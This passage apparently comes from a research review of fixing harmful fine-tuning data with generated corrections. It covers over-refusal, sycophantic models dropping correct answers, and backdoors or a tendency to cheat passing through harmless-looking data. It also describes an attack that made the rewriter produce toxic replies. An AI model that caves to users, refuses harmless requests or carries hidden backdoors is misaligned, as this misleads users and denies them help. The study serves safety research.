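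Wording related to the trigger can also bring a behaviour back, so testing only the exact trigger isn't enough. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Afterwards, some models claimed to be Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied greatly between training runs, so a developer should test more than one run.

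The model's internal activations may help in choosing which prompts to test. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that most strongly bring back suppressed behaviour produce activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than textual similarity. The method needs a known prompt to compare against, so it is more useful for extending a list of suspected triggers than for finding an unknown trigger.

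The tests should also cover different kinds of task. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which safety training eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model carried out longer tasks on its own.

Related subjects need testing too, even when every training answer is acceptable. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on good advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models applied the same advice to people's private data, and their rate of misaligned answers on privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Their scores on general alignment tests barely changed. Adding up to four times as much general safety data didn't reliably help, but adding good answers about privacy did. A correction that is right for its own prompt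 could presumably cause the same kind of problem.

The developer should run the same prompts on the original model and on the harmful model before correction. The original model's results show how much misbehaviour the prompts cause by themselves, and the harmful model's results show whether the prompts can reveal the problem. Without the second comparison, a rate of zero after correction might only mean that the developer picked the wrong trigger. To compare replacement with dilution or deletion, the developer would also need to train models on each version of the data and test them all with the trigger.

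Evaluations should report results separately for each question and type of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours, and that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts. In the mixtures of code and chat, some questions produced fewer misaligned answers as the share of insecure code rose, although the average went up.

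Rare failures also take many samples to detect. At a true rate of 0.41%, a developer would need about 730 triggered answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Epifano's 1,120 answers per model would be enough if the prompts included the right trigger, though the set could still miss a failure limited to one or two questions.

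## Do generated corrections pull the model away from the data it was meant to learn?

In Optimus's tests, replacing toxic replies changed the chatbots' ordinary conversation only slightly. But corrective examples also reflect the rewriter's habits, and a model trained on many of them may refuse too much, repeat itself or lose other abilities. The risk depends on the rewriter and on how similar the corrections are to each other.

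### Measuring ordinary conversation

Cheruvu and colleagues gave each chatbot 1,000 harmless messages and measured quality in three ways. The first was perplexity on the real replies to those messages.

The second measure, Frechet BERT distance, compares the chatbot's own replies with the real ones as two groups. A language model called RoBERTa turns each reply into a vector. If the real replies have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the chatbot's have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, the standard formula for the squared distance is

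$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the chatbot's typical reply differs from the real ones. The second grows when its replies vary too little or too much, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same pleasant answer would score poorly. Lower is better for both perplexity and distance.

The third measure, GRADE, uses a trained model to score from 0 to 1 how well a reply fits the message before it. It doesn't need a real reply for comparison.

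Replacing harmful examples with generated corrections gave an average perplexity of 11.88 across all three chatbots and both toxic datasets, compared with 10.92 after training on clean data. The average distance was 0.616 compared with 0.564, and average coherence was 0.621 compared with 0.628.

The corrections account for only part of these differences. Chatbots trained on the toxic replies already had an average perplexity of 11.58 and a distance of 0.568, perhaps because toxic examples took the place of ordinary conversations. Compared with those chatbots, replacement added only about 0.3 to perplexity and 0.05 to distance. Cheruvu and colleagues say that deletion did little harm to these measures, but they give no figures to compare with those for replacement.

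### Stock and tailored replies

The costs varied between chatbots. These figures average the two toxic datasets and, where there were corrections, the three detectors:

| Chatbot | Measure | Clean data | Toxic replies kept | Stock replies | Tailored replies |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BlenderBot | Perplexity | 9.51 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 10.20 |
| BlenderBot | Distance | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
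| BlenderBot | Coherence | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| BART | Perplexity | 18.39 | 19.32 | 19.32 | 21.11 |
| BART | Distance | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| BART | Coherence | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2 | Perplexity | 4.87 | 5.57 | 5.55 | 5.32 |
| Llama-2 | Distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2 | Coherence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Cheruvu and colleagues report that tailored replies made the chatbots at least as coherent as stock replies did in 17 of 18 settings. They also report that tailored replies moved the chatbots further from the ordinary data. Average perplexity was 14.18 with tailored replies and 12.27 with stock replies, and the distance was 0.754 with tailored replies and 0.690 with stock replies.

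Those averages exaggerate the difference because they include only the settings that met the toxicity goal. Stock replies met it in two more settings, both with Llama-2, whose perplexity and distance are much lower than the other chatbots'. Across all 18 settings, tailored replies still gave higher perplexity (12.21 vs. 11.56) but slightly lower distance (0.608 vs. 0.624). Distance was greater with tailored replies for BART and with stock replies for BlenderBot.

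BlenderBot may have started apologising in response to ordinary messages, much as Xu and colleagues' chatbot changed the subject too often. Cheruvu and colleagues don't report how often the apology appeared in ordinary conversation, and the problem would be hard to detect from perplexity. Suppose a chatbot gave the stock apology to one ordinary message in five and was otherwise unchanged. Each real reply would become 20% less likely, which would add $-\ln(0.8)/12$, or about 0.019, to the average loss per token of a 12-token reply and raise perplexity by only 2%.

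### What DPO adds to the cost

Llama-2's perplexity was higher after DPO than after replacement. On the offensive dataset, with the Llama-2-Chat detector and tailored replies, it was 6.22 after DPO and 4.82 after replacement, compared with 4.27 for the chatbot trained on clean data. But DPO raised coherence from 0.604 to 0.624.

The tests of longer DPO training with Perspective, on the specialized dataset with $\beta$ at 0.1, show what each reduction in toxicity cost:

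| Learning rate | Passes through the pairs | Response toxicity rate | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1 | 21.8% | 5.63 | 0.602 |
| Low | 3 | 18.9% | 5.65 | 0.602 |
| Normal | 1 | 15.7% | 5.71 | 0.611 |
| Normal | 2 | 11.9% | 5.85 | 0.624 |
| Normal | 3 | 7.5% | 6.05 | 0.620 |

At the normal learning rate, going from one pass to three halved the toxicity rate and raised perplexity by 6%. That seems a good tradeoff for a general chatbot, especially as coherence did not fall. Although the chatbot became worse at predicting small talk between crowdworkers, its replies to it were not visibly worse. A developer who needs the model to reproduce a particular style might care more about the rise in perplexity.

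### Answers the model wouldn't have written

A correction can be accurate and still be very different from what the trained model would have written. If another model generated it, it may have longer sentences, other phrases or a different order of points. Each unlikely token adds to the loss, so training changes the weights to copy this style as well as the content. These changes can make the model lose abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

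On-policy data avoids much of this mismatch. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the model rewrite its own training answers. They gave the model each prompt $u_i$ with the dataset's answer $a_i$ as a reference, and asked it to write its own response:

$$\tilde a_i \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid u_i, a_i)$$

For mathematics problems, the new answer replaced the original only if both had the same final result. The model then trained on the prompt and the chosen answer in the ordinary way, without seeing the reference.

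They tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. After training on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | Original answers | Self-written answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics accuracy | 29.4% | 31.9% | 34.4% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 99.8% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Safe responses when the request includes a jailbreak | 88.9% | 54.8% | 65.6% |
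| Responses preferred to an older OpenAI model's | 66.0% | 23.4% | 66.7% |

In the last row, GPT-4 compared the responses to 805 general instructions. Some of the fall to 23.4% may come from the model copying the brief style of the mathematics solutions, but users would notice that change too. Training on answers the model wrote itself prevented this loss entirely, but only partly prevented the loss of safety.

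Training on an outside coding dataset did not do this kind of damage. The model's responses won 76.5% of comparisons after training on the dataset's original answers and 76.1% after training on answers the model wrote itself.

This form of self-distillation would be a poor way to fix harmful examples, because the model would be restating a bad reference answer. It would have to correct the answer instead, and should do so before fine-tuning, while it still behaves well.

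Optimus's results offer some indirect evidence that corrections work better when the model that writes them is similar to the model trained on them. Llama-2-Chat wrote all the tailored replies. Compared with stock replies, they lowered the perplexity of the Llama-2 chatbot but raised that of BART and BlenderBot. However, the Llama-2 chatbot was also much larger, and Cheruvu and colleagues trained it with an adapter instead of updating all its weights.

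Corrections written by one model can work for training another. Epifano used a Gemini model to correct training data for Qwen and Gemma, and misalignment fell in both. But nobody has compared those corrections with ones that Qwen wrote for itself.

### Having the model write its own safety data

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) is meant to preserve safety training when a developer fine-tunes a model on a harmless task. Mixing in the original safety data would help, but companies rarely release it, so the method has a model write both the prompts and the answers for a substitute dataset.

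Fang and colleagues first tell the model that it once refused a request about a subject such as theft or self-harm, and ask it to repeat the request. The model generates 512 requests for each of 38 subjects. They remove near-duplicates, off-topic requests, and requests with unusually high or low perplexity. The model then answers the remaining requests, and a guardrail model flags unsafe answers. Finally, they give the model each flagged request again with an instruction to refuse it, and replace the unsafe answer with the refusal. The process takes about 13 minutes on one high-end GPU.

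The formal argument compares the original safety data with the generated data. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts in the original data and $\mu(a\mid u)$ the distribution of its answers. The generated data has prompts from $\hat D$ and answers from the model, $p_\theta(a\mid u)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{generated}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{u\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid u))\big]$$

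The difference between the generated examples and the original training data splits into two parts because the probability of an example is the probability of its prompt times the probability of its answer, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The first part measures how much the prompts differ, and the second measures how far the model's answers are from the ones it originally learned from. Fang and colleagues expect the second part to be small because safety training was designed to reduce it.

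This check was possible only for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the generated answers scored 0.646 against the original ones, while three public safety datasets averaged 0.244. The prompts were less similar, at 0.455, but still closer to the originals than the public datasets' prompts were.

During fine-tuning, a share $r$ of the examples comes from the generated data. This is equivalent to giving the safety loss a weight of $\lambda = r/(1-r)$ relative to the task loss, or 0.11 when $r$ is 10%. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses to test requests after fine-tuning on five tasks with this mixture:

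| Safety data added | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| OLMo's original data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| Generated by the model | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Training on BeaverTails badly damaged three of the models, even though Fang and colleagues kept only answers labelled safe. They blame noisy examples. Poor labels and unfamiliar writing could both have contributed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

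Accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks usually changed by less than one percentage point. An exception was Mistral's accuracy on a test of pronouns, which fell from 82.4% to 73.1% with the generated data, although the result varied widely between runs.

One of their tests comes close to comparing correction with deletion. When they removed Llama 3's unsafe answers from the generated data, 4.99% of its test responses were unsafe after fine-tuning, compared with 0.58% when they replaced those answers with refusals. They also drew up to half of the safety examples from the corrected cases, so the larger share of difficult requests probably contributed. For OLMo 2, which produced few unsafe answers before correction, the rates were 0.55% with removal and 0.50% with replacement.

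Adding more generated safety data sometimes made the model less safe. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3 gave unsafe responses to 0.86% of one set of jailbreak prompts when the generated share was 10%, and to 8.07% when it was 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much generated data adds noise. Their theoretical limit on the loss of safety does not predict this increase, because it includes a term proportional to $1/\lambda$, which shrinks as the generated share grows.

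They also measured only harmful responses and task accuracy, not whether the models refused too much. One response they describe as a failure came from Llama 3, which agreed to write a murder scene for a crime novel. Replacing that response with a refusal would make the model less useful to novelists, and their tests would not detect this.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, in which a model refuses safe questions, appeared soon after developers began adding generated safety examples to open models. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added up to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made Meta's original LLaMA much safer without a noticeable loss on standard benchmarks. With too many, the model began to refuse questions such as how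 to kill weeds, which are safe but resemble dangerous ones.

The wording of the refusals seems to cause much of this. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each safety answer into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons that followed. They trained four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety answers were written. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmless questions that look dangerous and two sets of harmful requests:

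| Safety answers in the training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 60% and 54% | 2% and 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons that name the particular request | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

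After training on refusal sentences with reasons, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how, but still warned against blowing up a house. Kim and Kim infer that a fixed refusal sentence leads the model to rely on alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. Safety fell slightly on one set of harmful requests, but resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed.

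This is a reason to be cautious about using stock replies in corrective examples. Optimus's stock apology begins with "I'm sorry" whatever the message was about. The chatbots could learn to give it to anyone who uses an angry or distressing word. The team's harmless test messages might not reveal this, because they were taken from friendly small talk and would contain few such words.

Refusals can also spread to messages that look nothing like the harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model during safety fine-tuning. In the early and middle stages, its probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10%. The paper attributes this to the similarity between prompts inside the model. When two prompts are similar in this sense, the weight changes that teach the model to refuse one also make it more likely to refuse the other.

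Adding ordinary data doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless examples built around phrases that the model had learned to associate with refusal. The model still over-refused strongly with the general instructions, while the smaller set gave a better balance between safety and usefulness. A developer who corrects hostile messages could similarly add harmless messages that use the same vocabulary and give them normal answers.

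Corrections that answer the question seem to carry less risk. After corrective replay, Epifano's models gave fewer answers that looked like refusals (71 to 80 out of 1,120) than the original Qwen did in a separate sample (124). The models in the reward-hacking experiment gave more (237 to 306), but the number was high whether or not Epifano had corrected their data. However, the questions were open ones about the model's values and plans, not harmless ones with dangerous-sounding words.

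### Replies that all sound alike

Even good corrections may be too similar to each other. If one rewriter follows the same instructions to answer thousands of hostile messages, the model may learn a single tone for all of them. Cheruvu and colleagues didn't measure the variety of their tailored replies. They did measure Fréchet distance, which is sensitive to variety, but only on replies to harmless messages, so it can't show whether replies to hostile ones became repetitive.

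Some related evidence comes from work on training data for safety classifiers. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) generated harmful examples by adding a vector to a model's internal activations. The more strongly they pushed the model towards the desired trait, the less varied its responses became. Only 41 of 136 versions of the method produced better training data than ordinary prompting did, and success depended on balancing the desired trait, coherence and variety. A prompt that demands empathy might narrow a rewriter's replies in the same way, but Deshpande and colleagues didn't test corrective examples.

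One of their measures, how much a text compresses, is easy to apply to corrections. Repetitive text compresses well, so a developer could compress the corrections and an equal length of ordinary replies from the same dataset. If the corrections shrink much more than the replies, the rewriter is probably repeating itself. Varying its instructions or using several rewriters might reduce the repetition.

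### Repeated training on generated text

Another concern with generated data is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output become steadily less varied and less accurate. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models became worse at predicting real text. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

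A simple example shows how the loss builds up. Suppose that a model consists only of a normal distribution, which it fits to $n$ numbers by maximum likelihood. It then generates $n$ new numbers for the next model to fit. The fitted variance is on average slightly too small, by a factor of $1-1/n$, so after $t$ rounds its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[v_t] = v_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

where $v_0$ is the variance of the real data. With 100 numbers, one round loses 1% of the variance and 100 rounds lose about 63%. Real language models make other errors too, but these can also accumulate when each model learns only from the last one.

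Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that adding new generated data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, avoided collapse in their experiments. They also proved that in a simple regression model the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are.

A single round of corrections is very different from the process that causes collapse. In Epifano's main experiment, the corrections made up one eighth of the examples. Optimus replaced at most about 30% of its offensive dataset and 10% of its specialized one, and left the other conversations unchanged. The rewriter also responded to prompts already in the data. GPT-4o had written the bad medical advice in Epifano's data, so replacing it removed no human writing.

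The risk would be greater for a chatbot that keeps learning from its own conversations. Its corrected replies could influence what it says in later conversations, which could then be used in the next round of training. Including the original human conversations in every round should limit the drift. This would not by itself make the replies to hostile messages more varied, since the only human replies to those messages may be the ones the developer needs to replace.

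### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

The damage from the bad medical advice barely showed up in Epifano's multiple-choice tests. Across 17 fine-tuned versions of Qwen, the largest change from the original model was 0.31 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 0.83 points on a group of clinical tests. One model's score on a small anatomy test changed by 3.7 points. Epifano had set a 3-point drop as the threshold in advance, and no version of the training data reached it with every random seed.

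The judge's scores for written answers, by contrast, fell from 93 to at most 40 after training on the unedited mixture, while models trained with a quarter of the bad advice corrected scored between 52.8 and 54.8. The multiple-choice tests therefore did not detect the original damage, the improvement from the corrections or the remaining damage.

This makes sense if harmful training mostly changes a model's output rather than the knowledge stored in it. An exam question lists the correct treatment among its options, so the model only has to select it. When a user asks for advice, the model has to name the treatment itself, and it has learned to recommend something else.

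These tests also miss other kinds of damage. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on a dataset of function calls, its scores on general-knowledge benchmarks changed by less than a point, but its responses to general instructions won only 35.5% of comparisons, down from 66.0%. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the Llama model trained on refusal sentences averaged 54.1% on six standard benchmarks and the one trained on reasons alone averaged 53.3%, even though the first model refused far more harmless questions.

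Three of Fang and colleagues' five accuracy tasks were also multiple-choice, so the small losses in accuracy are less reassuring than they look. The other two, both in mathematics, required written solutions, but neither would reveal a change in how the model gives advice or talks to someone in distress.

To catch such changes, a developer can set aside some prompts before training and have a judge compare the model's written answers from before and after training, as Epifano did with medical questions. For a chatbot, the prompts should include harmless messages with hostile or distressing words, because a model trained on corrections is most likely to apologise to these when it should answer them.

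## Can the rewriter pass on its own errors or hidden traits?

A rewriter can pass on visible errors and, under some conditions, could pass on traits that don't show in its corrections. Few of Epifano's corrections were clearly bad, although two judge models differed on how many had smaller faults. Nobody appears to have tested corrective examples for hidden traits, so the evidence on those traits comes from other kinds of model-written data.

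### Errors in the corrections

Epifano had two OpenAI models score the 1,712 corrections of bad medical advice, from 0 (no bad advice) to 100. These are the numbers that scored above 50 and the numbers that failed a stricter check:

| Judge | Scored above 50 | Failed the stricter check |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 (0.1%) | 8 (0.47%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 (0.8%) | about 135 (7.9%) |

On the stricter check, GPT-5.6 Luna failed about 17 times as many corrections as GPT-4.1. Nearly all the corrections were far better than the originals, so the stricter check probably depended on small differences. Epifano's judges gave the trained models' answers closely correlated alignment scores, but a high correlation mostly reflects answers that are plainly good or bad, and it can hide disagreement about borderline ones. For example, the scores of GPT-4o and a Gemini judge correlated at 0.949, but their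 agreement on which answers counted as misaligned was only 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Both judges could have accepted the same mistake, and Epifano doesn't report having a clinician read the corrections, so neither failure rate can be treated as the true error rate.

The corrections that failed stayed in the data, because Epifano checked the batch only as a whole. The average score of 1.7 does limit how bad the batch can be. No score is below zero, so

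$$\text{share scoring 50 or more} \le \frac{1.7}{50} = 3.4\%$$

or at most 58 of the 1,712. This rules out a rewriter that often repeats the bad advice, at least as far as the judge can recognise it. It doesn't guarantee that any particular correction is safe. It also can't distinguish 58 unrelated slips from one mistake repeated 58 times, which would be worse, because the model would see the same wrong treatment again and again.

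In the main experiment, 14 bad corrections hardly mattered beside the 5,137 bad answers that Epifano left in place. Such errors would matter more to a developer who corrected every answer and assumed the harm was gone. At the same error rates, correcting all 6,849 answers would leave about 56 that scored above 50 and about 540 that failed GPT-5.6 Luna's stricter check. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, about 300 pieces of bad advice were enough to misalign a model. The comparison is rough, because a correction that fails a strict check is probably much milder than deliberately bad advice and would be mixed with thousands of good corrections.

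Using one model for several jobs can make its errors harder to catch. In the experiments that selected the most harmful answers, the Gemini model that wrote the corrections also rated the answers for harm. If it wrongly classified a treatment as safe, it would be less likely to select an answer recommending that treatment, and less likely to fix the answer if it did select it.

### When someone attacks the rewriter

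Cheruvu and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to make the rewriter itself produce toxic replies. The attack worked on 10.54% of the targeted prompts. The final response toxicity rate was 17.3%, compared with 50.06% without a defence and 13.1% for a chatbot trained on clean data with no attack.

The attack undid a noticeable part of the defence's benefit, since Optimus had reached 3.2% on the same kind of data when nobody attacked the rewriter. Cheruvu and colleagues instead emphasise how close 17.3% is to 13.1%.

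A toxic correction can do more damage than a toxic reply that the detector misses, because DPO treats the correction as the preferred answer. A developer could reduce this risk by running the detector on the corrections too and replacing any that fail with the stock apology. The apology doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to manipulate it.

### Traits that the text doesn't show

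Subliminal learning can pass a trait from a teacher model to a student through apparently unrelated output. In one case, it made a model answer in German after training on lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues followed much the same procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose cats.

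The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named cats 3% of the time with full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest possible adapters. Penalties that kept the student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues also produced subliminal learning with full fine-tuning when they used 500,000 lists, contrary to Nief and colleagues' conclusion that it occurs only with adapters.

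This matters for corrective examples because developers often train with adapters. Epifano's main experiments used the smallest kind, but on one layer instead of throughout the model, and with only 1,712 corrections. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, only the smaller adapters clearly picked up the preference when trained on 10,000 number lists.

The traits in these experiments are mostly simple. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing a teacher in this way passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed with a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes the transfer of a backdoor and of a tendency to cheat when acting as an agent. Both results show that harmful traits can pass through apparently harmless data, although the effect was sensitive to the setup.

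### Why a shared base model matters

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that both start with weights $\theta_0$, and that a small change $v$ to the weights gives the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's output on some unrelated prompt changes with its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $Jv$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

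$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}Jv, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\lVert Jv\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompt is about. If the student has a different base model, its weights play different roles from the teacher's, so its training step need not line up with $v$.

The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't show that the trait will become strong enough to notice. Also, the teacher in the experiments gets its trait from an instruction, not from a change in its weights. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that such an instruction acts much like a fixed direction added to the model's activations. It extracted directions for ten traits from each of two models. Adding a direction made trait-influenced text easier to predict, most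 reliably when the text and the direction came from the same model. Directions from each of two versions of OLMo 3 7B also worked on the other version's text.

Using different base models for the rewriter and the student doesn't fully prevent hidden traits from passing between them. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models, and they discuss a related effect, called phantom transfer, that is closer to the case of corrective examples. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and filters remove any answer that seems to refer to the preference. The preference can still pass to a student with a different base model. Later work found that the answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and judge models could often identify.

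### Choosing a rewriter

These results complicate the advice to use on-policy data. Corrections written by the model being trained may limit forgetting, but subliminal transfer is also easier when the rewriter and the trained model share a base model.

The safest way to combine the two is probably to have an untouched copy of the model write the corrections before fine-tuning. That copy has no traits that the student lacks, except any that the rewriting prompt gives it. The prompt works like the instruction to love cats, because the student trains on the resulting answers without seeing the prompt. This is partly the aim in Optimus, where the instruction to be prosocial is meant to influence the chatbot. But an unintended slant in the prompt could pass to the chatbot in the same way.

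A rewriter is riskier if it is a version of the base model already fine-tuned for another purpose, because it may have extra traits and be similar enough to the model being trained to pass them on. The same is true of a chatbot that has already learned the harmful behavior and writes its own corrections.

Models from the same family don't necessarily share a base in this sense. Cheruvu and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat to write corrections for the 7-billion-parameter version, which has different weights. Epifano's rewriter and student, Gemini and Qwen, come from different families. Subliminal transfer is therefore less likely in both cases, but neither study tested for it, and ordinary traits such as tone can pass between any two models.

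### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

DPO can pass on a trait without a shared base model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

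The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs involved more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. None of these showed the model giving in wrongly. A judge model also found that the preferred answers agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%).

The difference came from which models had written the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on this half alone, its sycophancy rate was 35%, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the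 variation in the sycophancy rate of the model trained on their answers.

Their explanation follows from the DPO objective. Let $p_C(a\mid u)$ and $p_R(a\mid u)$ be the probabilities that the writers of the preferred and rejected answers give to answer $a$ for prompt $u$. The best way to tell the two kinds of answer apart is by the ratio of these probabilities. With unlimited data and training, DPO would therefore lead to

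$$p_\theta(a\mid u) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid u)\left(\frac{p_C(a\mid u)}{p_R(a\mid u)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO trains a model towards anything more typical of the preferred answers' writer than of the rejected answers' writer, not just the difference the developer cares about. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious pairs using the probe method that Xiao and Aranguri had applied to contaminated preference data, but the sycophancy remained. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

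### Could corrective and toxic replies have a similar effect?

In Optimus's preference pairs, one model also writes all the tailored corrections, while the toxic replies come from many people and some chatbots. DPO could therefore strengthen the rewriter's other habits along with its politeness. Suppose an answer is twice as likely to come from the rewriter as from the original writers. With Optimus's $\beta$ of 0.3, training in the ideal case above would raise that answer's probability about tenfold relative to an answer equally typical of both. Real training stops well short of this but pushes in the same direction.

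It is hard to predict whether training on these pairs would make a chatbot more sycophantic. When the rejected reply is an insult and the correction is empathetic and non-judgemental, the pair might teach the chatbot to accommodate users more generally. In the toxicity-agreement examples, the rejected reply agrees with the user and a good correction doesn't, which should reduce sycophancy.

The small amount of data is somewhat reassuring. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of sycophancy that OLMo had after its full DPO stage, while Optimus's offensive dataset would produce about 11,000 and its specialized one about 2,000. But toxic and corrective replies differ much more sharply than two models' ordinary answers, so the 75,000 figure may not apply to Optimus. Cheruvu and colleagues measured toxicity and conversation quality, neither of which would show whether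 a chatbot gives in too easily.

Keeping the chatbot closer to its frozen copy may not prevent hidden effects either. Feng and colleagues trained models on preference pairs chosen to carry a hidden liking for owls, and raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 made the transfer stronger. Under the ideal formula, the transfer should have weakened, which is a reason not to rely on the formula for exact predictions.

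Epifano's method doesn't use DPO, so it should carry less of this risk. A developer who does use DPO could measure the rewriter's sycophancy beforehand and repeat Blank and colleagues' two-turn test on the finished chatbot.

### Checks and what they miss

Using several judges costs little, and their disagreements show which corrections to read. In Epifano's data, the judges' verdicts on the stricter check differed for roughly 130 of the 1,712 corrections, few enough for a specialist to review. Reading only those would miss mistakes that both judges accept, which are more likely if the judges learned from similar sources. It would also miss traits that don't show in the text. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

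People should also read a random sample of the corrections, including ones that every judge passed. A reader may notice changed claims that don't show up in a judge's average score, as with Epifano's reworded bad advice. But a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If 14 of 1,712 corrections are bad, a reader would need to check about 330 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The reader also needs to know the subject, since a wrong dose can look as plausible as a right one. Reading would not reveal a hidden trait such as a love of cats passed on through a list of numbers.

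Comparing rewriters can expose some problems that are missed by reading the corrected examples. A developer could have two unrelated models correct the same examples, train a copy of the student on each set, and look for differences in behaviour. Epifano made a similar comparison between the rewriter's answers and GPT-4o's, but looked at misalignment, so it wouldn't have shown a difference in sycophancy. The method also misses any trait that both rewriters share, which is a realistic problem because Blank and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were often more sycophantic.

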